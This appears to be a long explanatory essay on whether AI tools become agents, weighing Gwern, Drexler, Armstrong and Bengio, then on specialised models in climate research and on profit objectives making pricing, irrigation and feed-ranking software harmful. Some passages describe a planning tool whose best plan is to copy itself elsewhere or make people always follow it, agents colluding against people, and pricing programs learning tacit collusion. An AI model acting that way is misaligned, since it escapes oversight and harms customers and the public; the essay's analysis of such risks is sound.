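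The better the program gets, the more its owner gains by removing the engineer. If the program and the engineer each take a minute, removing the engineer cuts the total time from two minutes to one. Once the program needs only 0.6 seconds, removing the engineer cuts the total from 60.6 seconds to 0.6, making the process about 100 times faster. Gwern concludes that owners may eventually replace a person with a program that is worse in many respects, as long as it is much faster or cheaper.

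Gwern also doubts that the person using a tool will keep contributing anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players mostly chose between moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, he says, human mistakes were increasingly deciding games, and some were as trivial as a misclick. People who only approve a machine's choices also lose the skill they would need to correct it. He accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters can slow or stop the shift towards tools that act on their own, but he expects the pressure for it to remain.

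How strongly users push climate and resource tools towards acting on their own depends on how often someone has to decide and how long the other steps take. A reservoir manager who receives a new seasonal forecast once a month loses almost nothing by studying it for an hour. If UNEP's analysts stopped checking methane alerts, repairing the leaks would still take days or weeks. A battery that steadies the grid has to respond within seconds, so nobody can approve each action.

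People also still improve some forecasts. *Keeping humans in the loop improves flood forecasting*, an article in the earth-science magazine Eos, reports the first comparison of machine-learning models with a flood forecasting system in use. Tran and colleagues made the comparison at the California Nevada River Forecast Center, where professional forecasters work with traditional river models. The forecasters did better than the machine-learning models in several ways, including predicting streamflow and detecting floods, partly because they could recognise when a model was wrong. Most earlier studies had compared machine learning only with simplified historical simulations, which may have made it look better than it was.

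### Learning by choosing

Gwern thinks his argument about learning matters more. Some examples teach a system much more than others, so a system that can choose its examples needs fewer of them.

Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature at which a battery material breaks down, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. Testing at random temperatures would take roughly a thousand attempts. A program that chooses its own tests can start at 500 degrees, see whether the material survives, and keep testing the middle of the range that remains. Ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern cites a similar theoretical result, in which the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

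He finds similar choices at every level of an AI system. A network can choose which parts of an image to examine and how long to work on a problem. A training program can choose which examples to use or which network design to try. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to professional level, and then became superhuman by playing against itself. A robot arm trained only on a record of random movements might never get an example of a successful grip.

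A tool that learns only from human records may also be dangerous in unusual conditions. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so their records contain few of them, and the tool has not learned what to do when one occurs.

The examples support Gwern's claim that choice helps learning, but most of these choices give a system no power over the outside world. AlphaGo, for example, played against itself inside a computer. In Drexler's view, learning and competence are separable, so a developer can let a system explore during training and then stop it from learning or acting when people use it. This works well with a good simulator, but without one, a system that learns by trial and error has to make its mistakes on real fields, pumps or power lines.

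### Is an agent always at least as good as a tool?

Gwern offers what he calls a "trivial proof" that an agent can always match or exceed a tool. Let T be the set of things a tool can do, which is only to report, and let A be the set of things an agent can do, which includes reporting. If V is the value of the result, then:

best V using A ≥ best V using T, because A contains everything in T

Where acting doesn't help, the agent can refrain and do exactly what the tool does. Where acting helps, it can do better.

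The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and developers must work with the systems that training produces. Gwern himself says that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act, and that it must operate long enough for the benefits to outweigh the losses from exploring. He also accepts that agents are harder to build and may need much more computing to train.

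The proof applies in practice only if two further conditions hold. First, V has to measure what people care about. If it is a proxy, a larger set of actions also provides more ways to raise the score while making things worse. Second, the mistakes made while exploring must be tolerable. A water company cannot let a program find out by experiment which valve settings flood a town. The proof is therefore a good reason to expect agents to win at games and in simulations, but a much weaker reason to give them control of a reservoir.

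### When the best plan includes the planner

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, who studies the control of advanced AI, describes another way for a tool to become an agent. Suppose someone asks a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include money, energy, staff and the AI itself. If the AI is very capable, the best plan for almost any goal may be to let the AI pursue it directly. This need not be obvious from the plan, which might involve copying the software into another system, or getting people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

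Readers objected that a tool told to produce a plan and stop would do so. Armstrong replied that the plan could still be one that turns the tool into an agent. A stronger objection, in the case of narrow tools, is that his argument requires a tool that can consider changes to itself. Google Maps chooses between roads, and giving itself control of the car is not among its options. Armstrong acknowledged that his argument worked in a toy example and that finding out how far it applies to real systems would take much more work.

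A milder version could affect ordinary planning software. If a utility asks for the cheapest way to reduce leaks, and automatic valves are among the possible investments, the program may well recommend valves that it would control. It can arrive at this recommendation by comparing prices, without any desire for power. One of Armstrong's readers asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

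Tools that only give advice can also change the world through the people who follow it. Gwern points out that so many drivers follow navigation apps that the apps alter the traffic. If each driver takes their own fastest route, everyone's journey can become slower, an effect known as Braess's paradox. An irrigation advice tool with a million users would have a similar influence on a river, even if it didn't operate any gates itself.

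### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler's alternative is to divide large jobs into many services, which he defines as tasks that a system performs in bounded time with bounded resources. To design a wind turbine, for example, one system might propose designs, others might test them in simulation, and another might look for flaws. People would set the requirements and choose among the results. Some of the services might be agents, but none would have the whole project as its goal.

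He answers the speed argument by separating tactical decisions from strategic ones. He agrees that competition will push people to hand over decisions that have to be fast, such as those in missile defence and financial trading. Strategic decisions are different because the stakes are higher, there is more time, and people may disagree about what counts as success. If an AI system can make an excellent decision, it can also suggest several excellent options. A person in a hurry can pick one quickly, or approve in advance a strategy that includes rapid responses.

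Operators of the cooling software can avoid Amdahl's limit by reviewing the bounds within which it acts instead of approving each decision. A program that acts every five minutes makes 8,640 decisions in a 30-day month, and spending a minute approving each would take 144 hours. If operators instead spend eight hours a month reviewing the bounds, they spend about three seconds per decision. They still control what matters most to them, but the program now acts on its own within those bounds, which makes it a narrow agent.

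Drexler still defends this approach in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where he argues that people can direct even superhuman abilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas. He does not claim that the approach is safe by itself, since competition could still favour systems that give people what appeals to them rather than what is good for them, and anyone with a comprehensive set of AI services could use it to build a dangerous general agent. His strongest point against Gwern is that people who hold authority usually want to keep it. This applies more to ministers and chief executives than to the operator of a pumping station, whose employer may want to automate the job to save the salary.

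### Bengio's narrow agents and Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues agree with Gwern that competition favours agents, but see this as a reason for governments to coordinate. They argue that an AI system can escape human control only if it combines intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, meaning a preference for some outcomes over others, and that removing any one of these should prevent most such dangers.

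Developers limit a narrow agent's intelligence by training it on one task or distilling it from a more general model. They can also confine its actions to its field, such as driving a car or operating a laboratory robot. Bengio and colleagues think people might operate such agents safely. But they warn that two agents with complementary skills, each harmless alone, might cooperate at people's expense if that made their objectives easier to achieve, even if nobody had programmed them to. Drexler considers such collusion fragile and easy to disrupt by giving systems different knowledge and roles and having them check one another. Neither side has tested its view on the scale of a national grid or market.

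Bengio and colleagues prefer a system that is not an agent at all. Their proposed "Scientist AI" has one part that generates theories to explain the data and another that answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = sum over theories of P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

A theory gets a high probability if it fits the data and is short. Each extra bit of length halves its starting probability, so ten unnecessary bits divide it by 1,024. Suppose a river runs low in August, and the cause is equally likely to be less snow or more pumping from wells. If the snow theory gives a 90 per cent chance of low flow next August and the pumping theory gives 50 per cent, the system should average them and answer 70 per cent. The system does not benefit from either low or high flow.

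This design also answers part of the argument about learning. The system can recommend experiments by estimating how much each would reduce its uncertainty. Measuring the water level in the wells would be valuable here, because the two theories predict different levels. People decide whether to take the measurement and, if they do, add the result to the data. The system still gets much of the benefit of choosing its own examples.

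The Scientist AI is a research plan, and as of 2025, researchers had tried its main statistical methods only on small problems with short theories. It would also be easy to misuse, because a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, carrying out each answer and feeding back the results. Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of the system to block dangerous requests, but they say that technical safeguards also need the support of laws and treaties.

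Aguirre's argument for waiting applies even if agents are better, because people who lose control of a system may be unable to regain it. But a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't, so waiting is realistic only if its competitors have to wait too.

### Where specialists still win

Specialised language models have lost much of their advantage over general models, but general models are not yet better at every narrow task. If they were, the case for leaving out general agents would be weak.

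Weather prediction still depends on specialised models. *Zephyrus* (2025) notes that models trained on numerical weather data forecast well but cannot discuss their results, while language models can discuss them but cannot reason about such large sets of numbers. The researchers therefore had a language model call a forecasting model. Bengio and colleagues say that narrow systems are much more competent than people at predicting protein structures, playing chess and finding cancer in medical images, and can be better at these tasks than powerful general models.

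General models often do better when the task involves reading and reasoning about science. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tests how well models interpret images and other evidence from experiments. The 24 general models averaged 37.3 per cent, compared with 25.0 per cent for four science-specialised ones. The specialised Intern-S2 Preview, with 397 billion parameters, scored 29.0 per cent. In *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, Lama, Das and colleagues (2026) also found that strong general models gave the most correct answers, and concluded that the value of specialisation depends on the task and on how people use the model.

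A specialised model may be older or smaller than its rivals, so these averages do not isolate the effect of specialisation. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) instead compares scientific models with the general models they came from. Across 2,500 scientific concepts, the scientific models as a group scored worse on measures of factual accuracy, so further training on scientific text had apparently not made them more reliable.

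*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models, reports the opposite, that small specialised models often outperform much larger general ones because they don't spend capacity on casual conversation and other irrelevant material. Both findings can be true, because researchers usually build a specialised model for a task that suits one. A survey of such models will therefore contain many successes, while a broad test of scientific reasoning favours general models.

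Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *HydroAgent*, compared general agents with a human expert on a practical task in water management. Forecasters at the US National Weather Service use a model called CREST to predict flash floods, and someone has to calibrate it for each river. The agents could adjust 13 numbers, such as the soil's capacity to hold water, then run the simulation and compare it with the flow recorded at a gauge. The score was the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

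NSE = 1 − Σ(observed flow − simulated flow)² / Σ(observed flow − average observed flow)²

A perfect simulation scores 1. Zero is no better than assuming that the river always runs at its average level, and a negative score is worse than that. Each agent had up to 20 rounds. On one of the four test gauges, the best scores were:

| Who calibrated the model | Best score | Rounds used |
|---|---|---|
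| Human expert | 0.85 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.754 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.749 | 20 |
| Gemini 3-flash | 0.729 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.667 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1-pro | 0.627 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4-pro | 0.613 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5-pro | 0.250 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.159 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | −0.189 | 3 |

Only Opus 4.7 matched the expert on any of the four gauges, and it did so only once. The expert used a statistical search program, so the winner was a person with a narrow tool. These were the leading models of April 2026, and newer ones may do better. The results also illustrate the gap in Gwern's proof. GPT-5.4 could have used another 19 rounds to improve its answer, but it stopped after the first with a result worse than a flat line.

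Li and colleagues argue that the general agents lack experience of the task rather than intelligence. They propose training a small language model (4 billion parameters) to do the calibration. It learns first from 2,576 worked examples and then by practising on the simulator, which scores each attempt. The model is close to the narrow agent that Bengio and colleagues describe, since its tools only let it set the numbers, run the simulation and examine the results. However, GPT-5, a general model, produced the worked examples.

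### General agents in climate research

Climate researchers now often use general agents to operate or build narrow models. At an event in September 2026, Ignacio Lopez-Gomez of Google Research compared a weather model to a very good hammer, and an agent to a blacksmith who knows how to use all the tools. Columbia Climate School's *Event Recap* (2026) quotes him and several other researchers on what agents can do.

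The *Zephyrus* agent writes short programs that look up past weather, find places on a map, run forecasts and simulate the climate. It reads the results and decides what to do next. Its successor, *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), writes the discussions that forecasters publish to explain the coming days' weather. It can draw maps, examine them and call a program that tracks storms. In training, its "forecaster" returned the weather that actually followed, so the work concerns only how well an agent explains a forecast.

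*Probabilistic seasonal streamflow forecasting across California's snow-fed basins through agentic discovery* (Lopez-Gomez, Brenner and Schneider, 2026) gives the clearest example of an agent building a narrow tool. California's official forecasts of spring runoff (Bulletin 120) rely mainly on equations fitted to past records, and a warming climate is making those records a poorer guide. The researchers gave a general agent the task, some physical constraints and a measure of error. The agent searched for data, read earlier studies and wrote a first version of the forecasting program. A second system then tried many changes to the code and kept those that reduced the error, while the researchers reviewed the results and suggested new directions.

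The product, Flowracle, consists of three models made of decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no tests on the data. It can only forecast streamflow. For 2021 to 2025, years that the search had not used, its errors across 23 river basins were 36 per cent lower than Bulletin 120's in February, 18 per cent lower in March and 27 per cent lower in April. Its February forecasts were almost as accurate as the official ones issued in March, which gives reservoir managers nearly a month of extra warning. It did worse than Bulletin 120 in the Kern River basin, probably because few snow sensors are nearby and the official forecasts used aircraft measurements.

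This result is compatible with the flood forecasters' success in the same state, because they were predicting floods as they developed, where experience of a particular river helps, while Flowracle predicts volumes of water over months. The test covered only five years, but it supports both Gwern and Drexler. As Gwern would expect, a system that could choose its own data and designs found a better model. That model is a bounded service that people can run without any agent, which fits Drexler's view.

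*Discovering Crystal Structure Prediction Algorithms with an AI Co-Scientist* (2026) applies the same method to materials. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 searches for better ways to train a model that predicts crystal structures. It tests up to eight training programs at once and gives more computing power to the promising ones. The search runs by itself, although a researcher can intervene.

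Agents also save programmers' time. Stephan Hoyer of Periodic Labs told the Columbia event that he had considered adding a new method of calculating air movement to an atmospheric model, and had estimated that it might take a doctoral student three months. Claude did it in a couple of hours with very little supervision.

The same researchers described where agents fall short. Hoyer said that they are very good at tasks with answers a computer can check, but much worse where success is hard to measure, such as directing several years of research. Sameer Mohammed of Amazon's cloud business warned that an agent translating old climate code can introduce errors that cause no visible failure. *ClimAgent* (2026), which describes an agent for open-ended climate analysis, leaves to future work the related problem of checking that the models the agent combines obey physical laws. Pierre Gentine of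 Columbia worried that young scientists who rely on agents will not develop the intuition that comes from doing the work. Gwern expects much the same of people who only approve a machine's decisions.

### Which tools can do without agency

People can leave agency out of many finished tools and lose little. A runoff forecast, a methane alert and a list of candidate materials all lead to decisions that take days or years, so human review adds relatively little time. Cooling systems and grid batteries do need to act on their own, but a narrow agent can control them within limits that people set. Gwern's argument does not show that these jobs need a general agent.

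Agency is harder to leave out of research. ECMWF's weather model and UNEP's methane detector show that people can build excellent narrow tools without general agents, but researchers who refuse to use agents may now build the next tools more slowly. How much more slowly is uncertain. Lopez-Gomez said that Flowracle took one to two months, while he and his co-authors write that such work has usually taken specialists months of manual experiments. Hoyer's example suggests a much larger time saving, but it compares one afternoon with his own estimate, and neither case is a controlled test.

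An agent that writes forecasting code on an isolated computer can take far fewer actions than one that operates a dam, and hydrologists can test the code on past years before anyone depends on it. That makes research one of the safer places to use agents, if somebody does the testing. Lopez-Gomez argues that agents can write the tests too, so researchers can no longer use the work involved as an excuse for not checking. They still have to decide whether the tests are the right ones, and when an agent writes the code in two hours, that decision becomes the slowest step.

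## How a profit objective makes a bounded tool harmful

Most owners of energy and water tools set them to save or earn money. That often benefits everyone, as when cooling software cuts a data centre's use of electricity. But if a tool's actions also hurt other people, it can do its job perfectly and still leave the world worse off, even though it has no aims beyond its task and its owner intends no harm.

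### A farm's water controller

Suppose a farm buys a controller that decides how much water to pump onto its crops. From w units of water the farm earns:

earnings = 10w − w²/2

The early units help the crop most, and beyond 10 units more water does harm. The farm pays 2 for each unit. Each unit also costs the neighbours a further 3, because their wells run lower and they have to pump from deeper. So:

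farm's profit = (10w − w²/2) − 2w = 8w − w²/2

total welfare = farm's profit − 3w = 5w − w²/2

Total welfare here is the sum of everyone's gains and losses.

| Water used | Farm's profit | Neighbours' loss | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 27.5 | 15 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 8 | 32 | 24 | 8 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Before buying the controller, the farmer followed a rule of thumb and used 6 units of water. Total welfare was 12, close to the maximum of 12.5. The controller instead searches for the amount that maximizes the farm's profit. At w units, extra water adds earnings at a rate of 10 − w per unit, so profit peaks when that rate equals the price of 2, at 8 units. The farm's profit rises by 2, which makes the controller a success by the farm's own accounts, but the neighbours lose another 6 and total welfare falls by a third.

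The search worked, but the objective left out the neighbours' cost of 3. The controller would stop at 5 units, the best level for everyone, if it counted that cost or if the farm had to pay it. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and Arthur Pigou argued a century ago that governments should tax activities that cause one.

Either solution needs only a rough estimate of the neighbours' loss. The welfare lost by using w units instead of 5 is (w − 5)²/2. If an official estimates the neighbours' loss at 2 or 4 instead of 3, the controller will use 6 or 4 units, and welfare will fall by only 0.5. Leaving the neighbours' loss out is the same as setting it at zero. The controller will then use 8 units, and welfare will fall by 4.5.

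The flight-planning software in the American Airlines contrail trial included such a figure for the warming from contrails. The farmer has little reason to do the same, because using 5 units would cut the farm's profit by 4.5. The neighbours would gain 9, but they don't choose the controller's settings.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it for control. The usual short version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

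The water example shows one way this can happen. Among farms that use less than 5 units of water, those that use more have both higher profits and higher total welfare. A ministry that studied only such farms could reasonably conclude that profit was a good proxy for the public benefit of irrigation, and could subsidise controllers that maximise profit. The controllers would then take every farm to 8 units, whereas a less effective method might have stayed below 5. Between 5 and 8 units, profit keeps rising while welfare falls, and the ministry had no data from that range.

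For the farmer, however, profit was the aim rather than a proxy, and the controller achieved it. An owner who gains from the objective has no mistake to correct, unlike a ministry that finds it has chosen a poor measure and can choose a better one. If the ministry had justified its subsidy as a way to save water, and farms used the controllers to pump more, the result would be profit capture, in which a tool justified by a public benefit comes to serve whoever makes the most money from it.

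### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

Economists have closely studied the effects of profit objectives in pricing software, where customers bear the cost. Competition normally protects customers, because each seller can win business by undercutting the others. Sellers can escape this pressure by colluding. Economists call high prices collusion only when each seller keeps its price up because it expects the others to punish a cut.

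Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs could learn to do this on their own. In the main experiment, two simulated companies sold competing products, and each set its price by Q-learning, a basic method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table of estimates of the total profit, now and later, from charging a given price in a given situation. There were 15 possible prices, and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so the table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 cells. After each period the program updated the cell it had just used:

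new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit now + δ × best value in the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much the future counts. In the main experiment δ was 0.95.

To see how this can keep prices high, suppose that both companies charge a high price and earn 3 each period. With δ at 0.95, that stream of profit is worth 60. A company that undercuts its rival earns 5 at once, but the rival retaliates, so the next situation is worth only 55. The program compares:

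- keeping the price: 3 + 0.95 × 60 = 60
- cutting the price: 5 + 0.95 × 55 = 57.25

It therefore keeps the price. If δ were zero, it would compare only 3 with 5, and would cut.

The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually settled on those with the highest estimates. Nobody instructed them to cooperate, and they had no means of communicating. For each setting of the learning method, the researchers ran 1,000 sessions, and normally ended a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. They then calculated:

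Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A value of 0 means full competition, and 1 means the companies earn as much as if they had merged. The average was between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the settings. When one program cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to their earlier prices. Collusion weakened with more companies but was still substantial with three or four.

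High prices could mean that the programs had learned badly. To check, the researchers created conditions in which collusion should not be profitable. Reducing δ to 0.35, so that future profits mattered much less, lowered Δ from more than 0.8 to 0.16. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a rival, also made only modest gains. The programs competed when that was sensible, so they had evidently learned a more elaborate strategy in the main experiment.

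The experiment is less convincing as a guide to real markets. At a typical setting the programs took 850,000 periods to settle, which is over 2,300 years at one price change a day, or about 19 months at one a minute. Prices began to rise much earlier, however. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) also finds that more advanced programs can learn to collude much faster, though only in some runs. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) objects that there is no evidence that real sellers commonly use Q-learning, and cites work in which programs that explored enough did not collude. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes a separate experiment in which collusion broke down when the programs moved from their training environment to the market. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) proves that some learning methods never lead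 to collusion.

These disagreements suggest that pricing depends a good deal on how a program learns. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites a comparison of two designs with the same profit objective. Programs that learned only from the prices they had charged could keep prices close to the monopoly level. Programs competed when they also estimated what they would have earned at other prices. The second design was better for customers, but sellers would earn less if they all used it.

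The law gives firms that use pricing programs little reason to change. *Learning to Charge More* explains that collusion normally requires an agreement, so high prices are generally lawful if programs reach them without communicating. It also shows that Q-learning programs can get stuck at high prices even when they don't punish rivals for cutting prices, so a regulator who tests only for such punishment could miss the problem.

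### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Since 2013, they have had to report every price change to a government office immediately, so that drivers can find the cheapest fuel. Pricing software can use the same data to track rivals' prices. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2021), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied what happened after such software became widely available in 2017.

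The researchers had no list of the stations that had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how a station set prices, such as more price changes per day or faster reactions to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these appeared within four weeks. A well-run station might be more likely both to buy the software and to earn more. To separate the software's effect from that of good management, they predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since an individual manager's skill should not affect what the whole brand does.

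They then compared margins, the difference between the retail and wholesale price. In areas with two stations, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38 per cent, when both adopted the software, and did not change when only one did. Stations with no competitor in their postcode also saw no significant change in average margin. If the software had raised margins simply by predicting demand better, it should have helped those stations too. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition.

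Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, as one would expect if the programs needed time to learn. Stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. A station has little to gain from cutting its price if it expects its rival to match every cut.

The main result held up when the researchers revised their method. The later version, summarised by two of them (Clark and Ershov 2023), used four signs of adoption instead of three and identified 20 per cent of stations as adopters instead of 30 per cent. The average effect on margins rose from 9 to 15 per cent, but where every station adopted, the increase was still almost 40 per cent. The version published by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) reports the same pattern in areas with three stations. These findings rely on inferring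 which stations used the software, and the researchers know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any company. They also cannot tell whether rival stations used the same program.

The stations and their brands chose the profit objective, and the software's developers say most of their customers let the software run without human intervention. Where both stations adopted it, prices rose by about 4 cents a litre, so drivers paid about €2 more to fill a 50-litre tank.

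Petrol complicates the welfare calculation because burning it has an external cost. A litre releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a price rise of 4 cents has the same effect on a driver as a carbon tax of roughly €17 a tonne. The rise will discourage a little driving, which counts in its favour, but the extra money goes to the stations instead of the public.

Better-specified pricing programs seem possible. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test programs in simulated markets and flag any that respond to price cuts in ways that keep prices high. *The Illusion of Collusion* cites a simpler proposal by the economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, to ban programs that base their prices on competitors' prices. A program under that rule could still pursue profit by responding to the seller's own costs and sales.

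### Batteries on the grid

In electricity storage, the same behaviour could directly raise emissions. Grid battery owners make money by charging when power is cheap, often because wind or sunshine is plentiful, and selling when it is expensive. Each extra unit stored narrows the gap between the two prices. Suppose the gap is 80 − 2q when batteries store q megawatt-hours, and there are no running costs. Many competing owners would keep storing more until q was close to 40 and the gap had almost gone. If the owners acted together, they would maximise their joint profit, q × (80 − 2q), by storing only 20, which would keep the gap at 40. The other 20 megawatt-hours would go unstored, and a gas plant might have to supply that power in the evening.

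In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin simulated battery operators that used independent learning programs. The programs had data only on past market prices and their own earnings, and their objective was profit. They quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, without communicating. The researchers found that too little exploration during learning could be the cause, and that a regulator could improve the outcome by intervening at that stage. The simulation identifies a risk but does not show that real battery operators behave this way.

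### Rents set by shared software

A single supplier that advises many competitors can coordinate their prices directly, without their programs having to learn to do so. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement. The largest legal case about pricing software concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose programs recommend rents to landlords. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (White House, 2024) estimates that landlords used these programs for at least 10 per cent of all rental homes in the United States, and for nearly a quarter of those in apartment buildings.

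The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024. It alleged that the company's software used private information from competing landlords to set rents, and that it included features designed to limit rent cuts and align competitors' prices. The department also alleged that RealPage had hosted meetings where rival property managers shared sensitive information.

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) looked for signs of coordination in rents and occupancy across 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. In areas where more buildings had the same pricing program, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. If the program only helped landlords follow demand, its users' rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as more buildings in an area adopt it. Coordination could explain higher rents with lower occupancy, but so could a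 rise in local costs.

To tell the two explanations apart, Calder-Wang and Kim built a model of how renters in ten cities choose a home. They then tested whether the model fitted actual rents better if each landlord maximised its own profit or if all users of a program maximised their joint profit. The joint-profit assumption fitted better for each of the two leading programs before RealPage, which owned one, bought the other in 2017. They found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs. They did not have access to the software itself, and they stress that their test does not detect an act of collusion or settle its legality. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a January 2026 draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, investigates whether sharing information could have raised rents without collusion.

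The size of the effect is much less certain. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate in their February 2026 paper that coordination added an average of $25 a month to each apartment's rent in 2019, but their slides from the same month give $53. *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, a summary by the housing charity NLIHC, reports the White House economists' figure as $70, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023. On 4.2 million apartments, even $25 a month comes to $1.26 billion a year; Calder-Wang and Kim give a total of about $1.5 billion.

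Most of that money passes from renters to landlords, which is a different kind of harm from the one in the water example. Suppose landlords raise the monthly rent on 100 apartments from $1,500 to $1,525, and one tenant, who valued the home at $1,510, moves out. The other 99 tenants together pay $2,475 more. This transfer does not change total welfare, although many people would object to it. But if letting the empty apartment would have cost its landlord $300 a month, leaving it empty wastes $1,210 of value each month. The landlords still gain $1,275 overall, so software that maximises their joint profit will recommend the increase.

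RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025), and a judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Renters had begun filing their own lawsuits in late 2022 against the company and about 50 large apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). On 15 October 2026 a court approved 37 settlements worth $359,925,000, covering rents paid over about seven years. The renters' lawyers, Robins Kaplan, add on their page *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action* that the case continues against other defendants.

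The settling companies deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website. Some state claims remain unresolved. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that the attorneys general of four states and Washington, D.C., can seek fines and court orders but cannot bring claims on behalf of residents covered by the private settlements. In Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*, a group of states rejects RealPage's argument that the federal deal ends their case.

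If the lowest estimate of the mark-up is right, the renters' settlements equal less than four months of the mark-up. A company that expected to pay so little would still have a financial reason to coordinate. The federal settlement may matter more because it changes the software. RealPage can no longer use competing landlords' private data when it recommends a rent, and any private data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old. It must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor. Landlords can still use the software to pursue profit, but it gives them less help coordinating.

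### Feeds tuned for engagement

A free service's objective can harm its users. The program that ranks posts on a social network is a narrow system, and networks funded by advertising have often set it to maximise engagement, meaning likes, comments, shares and similar responses. Engagement brings in revenue. It is also a convenient proxy for what people value, so Goodhart's law applies more directly here than in the farmer's case.

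Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus (2021), in the *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, used internal documents to describe how Facebook scored posts. From 2017 the company counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five times as valuable as a like. A post with 30 angry reactions therefore scored 150, more than a post with 100 likes. Facebook's researchers later found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or abuse.

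Facebook reduced the weight in stages and set it to zero for anger in 2020. Its data scientists found that people then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity on the site did not change. Facebook had chosen the objective, and much of the harm fell on its users. By its own measurements, the company could have used a better-specified objective for the whole period with almost no loss to itself.

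Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking with the newest posts from accounts each user followed. The ranking showed people more political posts that expressed anger and more hostility towards the other political side. Users slightly preferred the ranking's selection overall, but not its political posts. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, but may also have shown people more posts from their own political side. A measure closer to what users want can therefore create a new problem, so companies need to test it too.

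### When profit-seeking tools help

The same studies also contain good evidence in favor of pricing software. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords who used it lowered their rents and filled more apartments than similar landlords who did not. In the recovery, they raised rents faster. Calder-Wang and Kim conclude that the software made rents more responsive to the market, which is useful in itself, since an apartment left empty because its owner is slow to cut the rent benefits nobody. In Germany, stations without a local competitor lowered their peak prices after adopting the software, and when only one of two stations in an area adopted it, that station's average margin did not rise.

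These benefits come mainly from predicting demand, and the harm mainly from weaker competition, so a regulator may be able to limit the harm and keep the benefits. For example, a landlord can respond to a recession by looking at its own empty apartments and at advertised rents. How well RealPage's software works under the new rules will depend on how much it relied on rivals' current leases.

Whether a profit objective does harm also depends on what people did before they had the tool. Some farmers overwater because they can't tell when the soil has had enough. On a farm that uses 10 units of water, the profit-maximising controller cuts this to 8, raising the farm's profit from 30 to 32 and total welfare from 0 to 8. The same controller did harm on the farm that used 6 units. A trial on wasteful farms would therefore find large benefits, but a ministry could be wrong to subsidise controllers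 everywhere because of that trial.

Suppose every farm in a district uses either 6 or 10 units of water, and all of them install the controller. Total welfare rises if more than a third of the farms were overwatering, and falls if fewer were. If the controllers also account for the cost to neighbours, welfare rises in both cases.

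## How cheaper production and use can cancel the benefit

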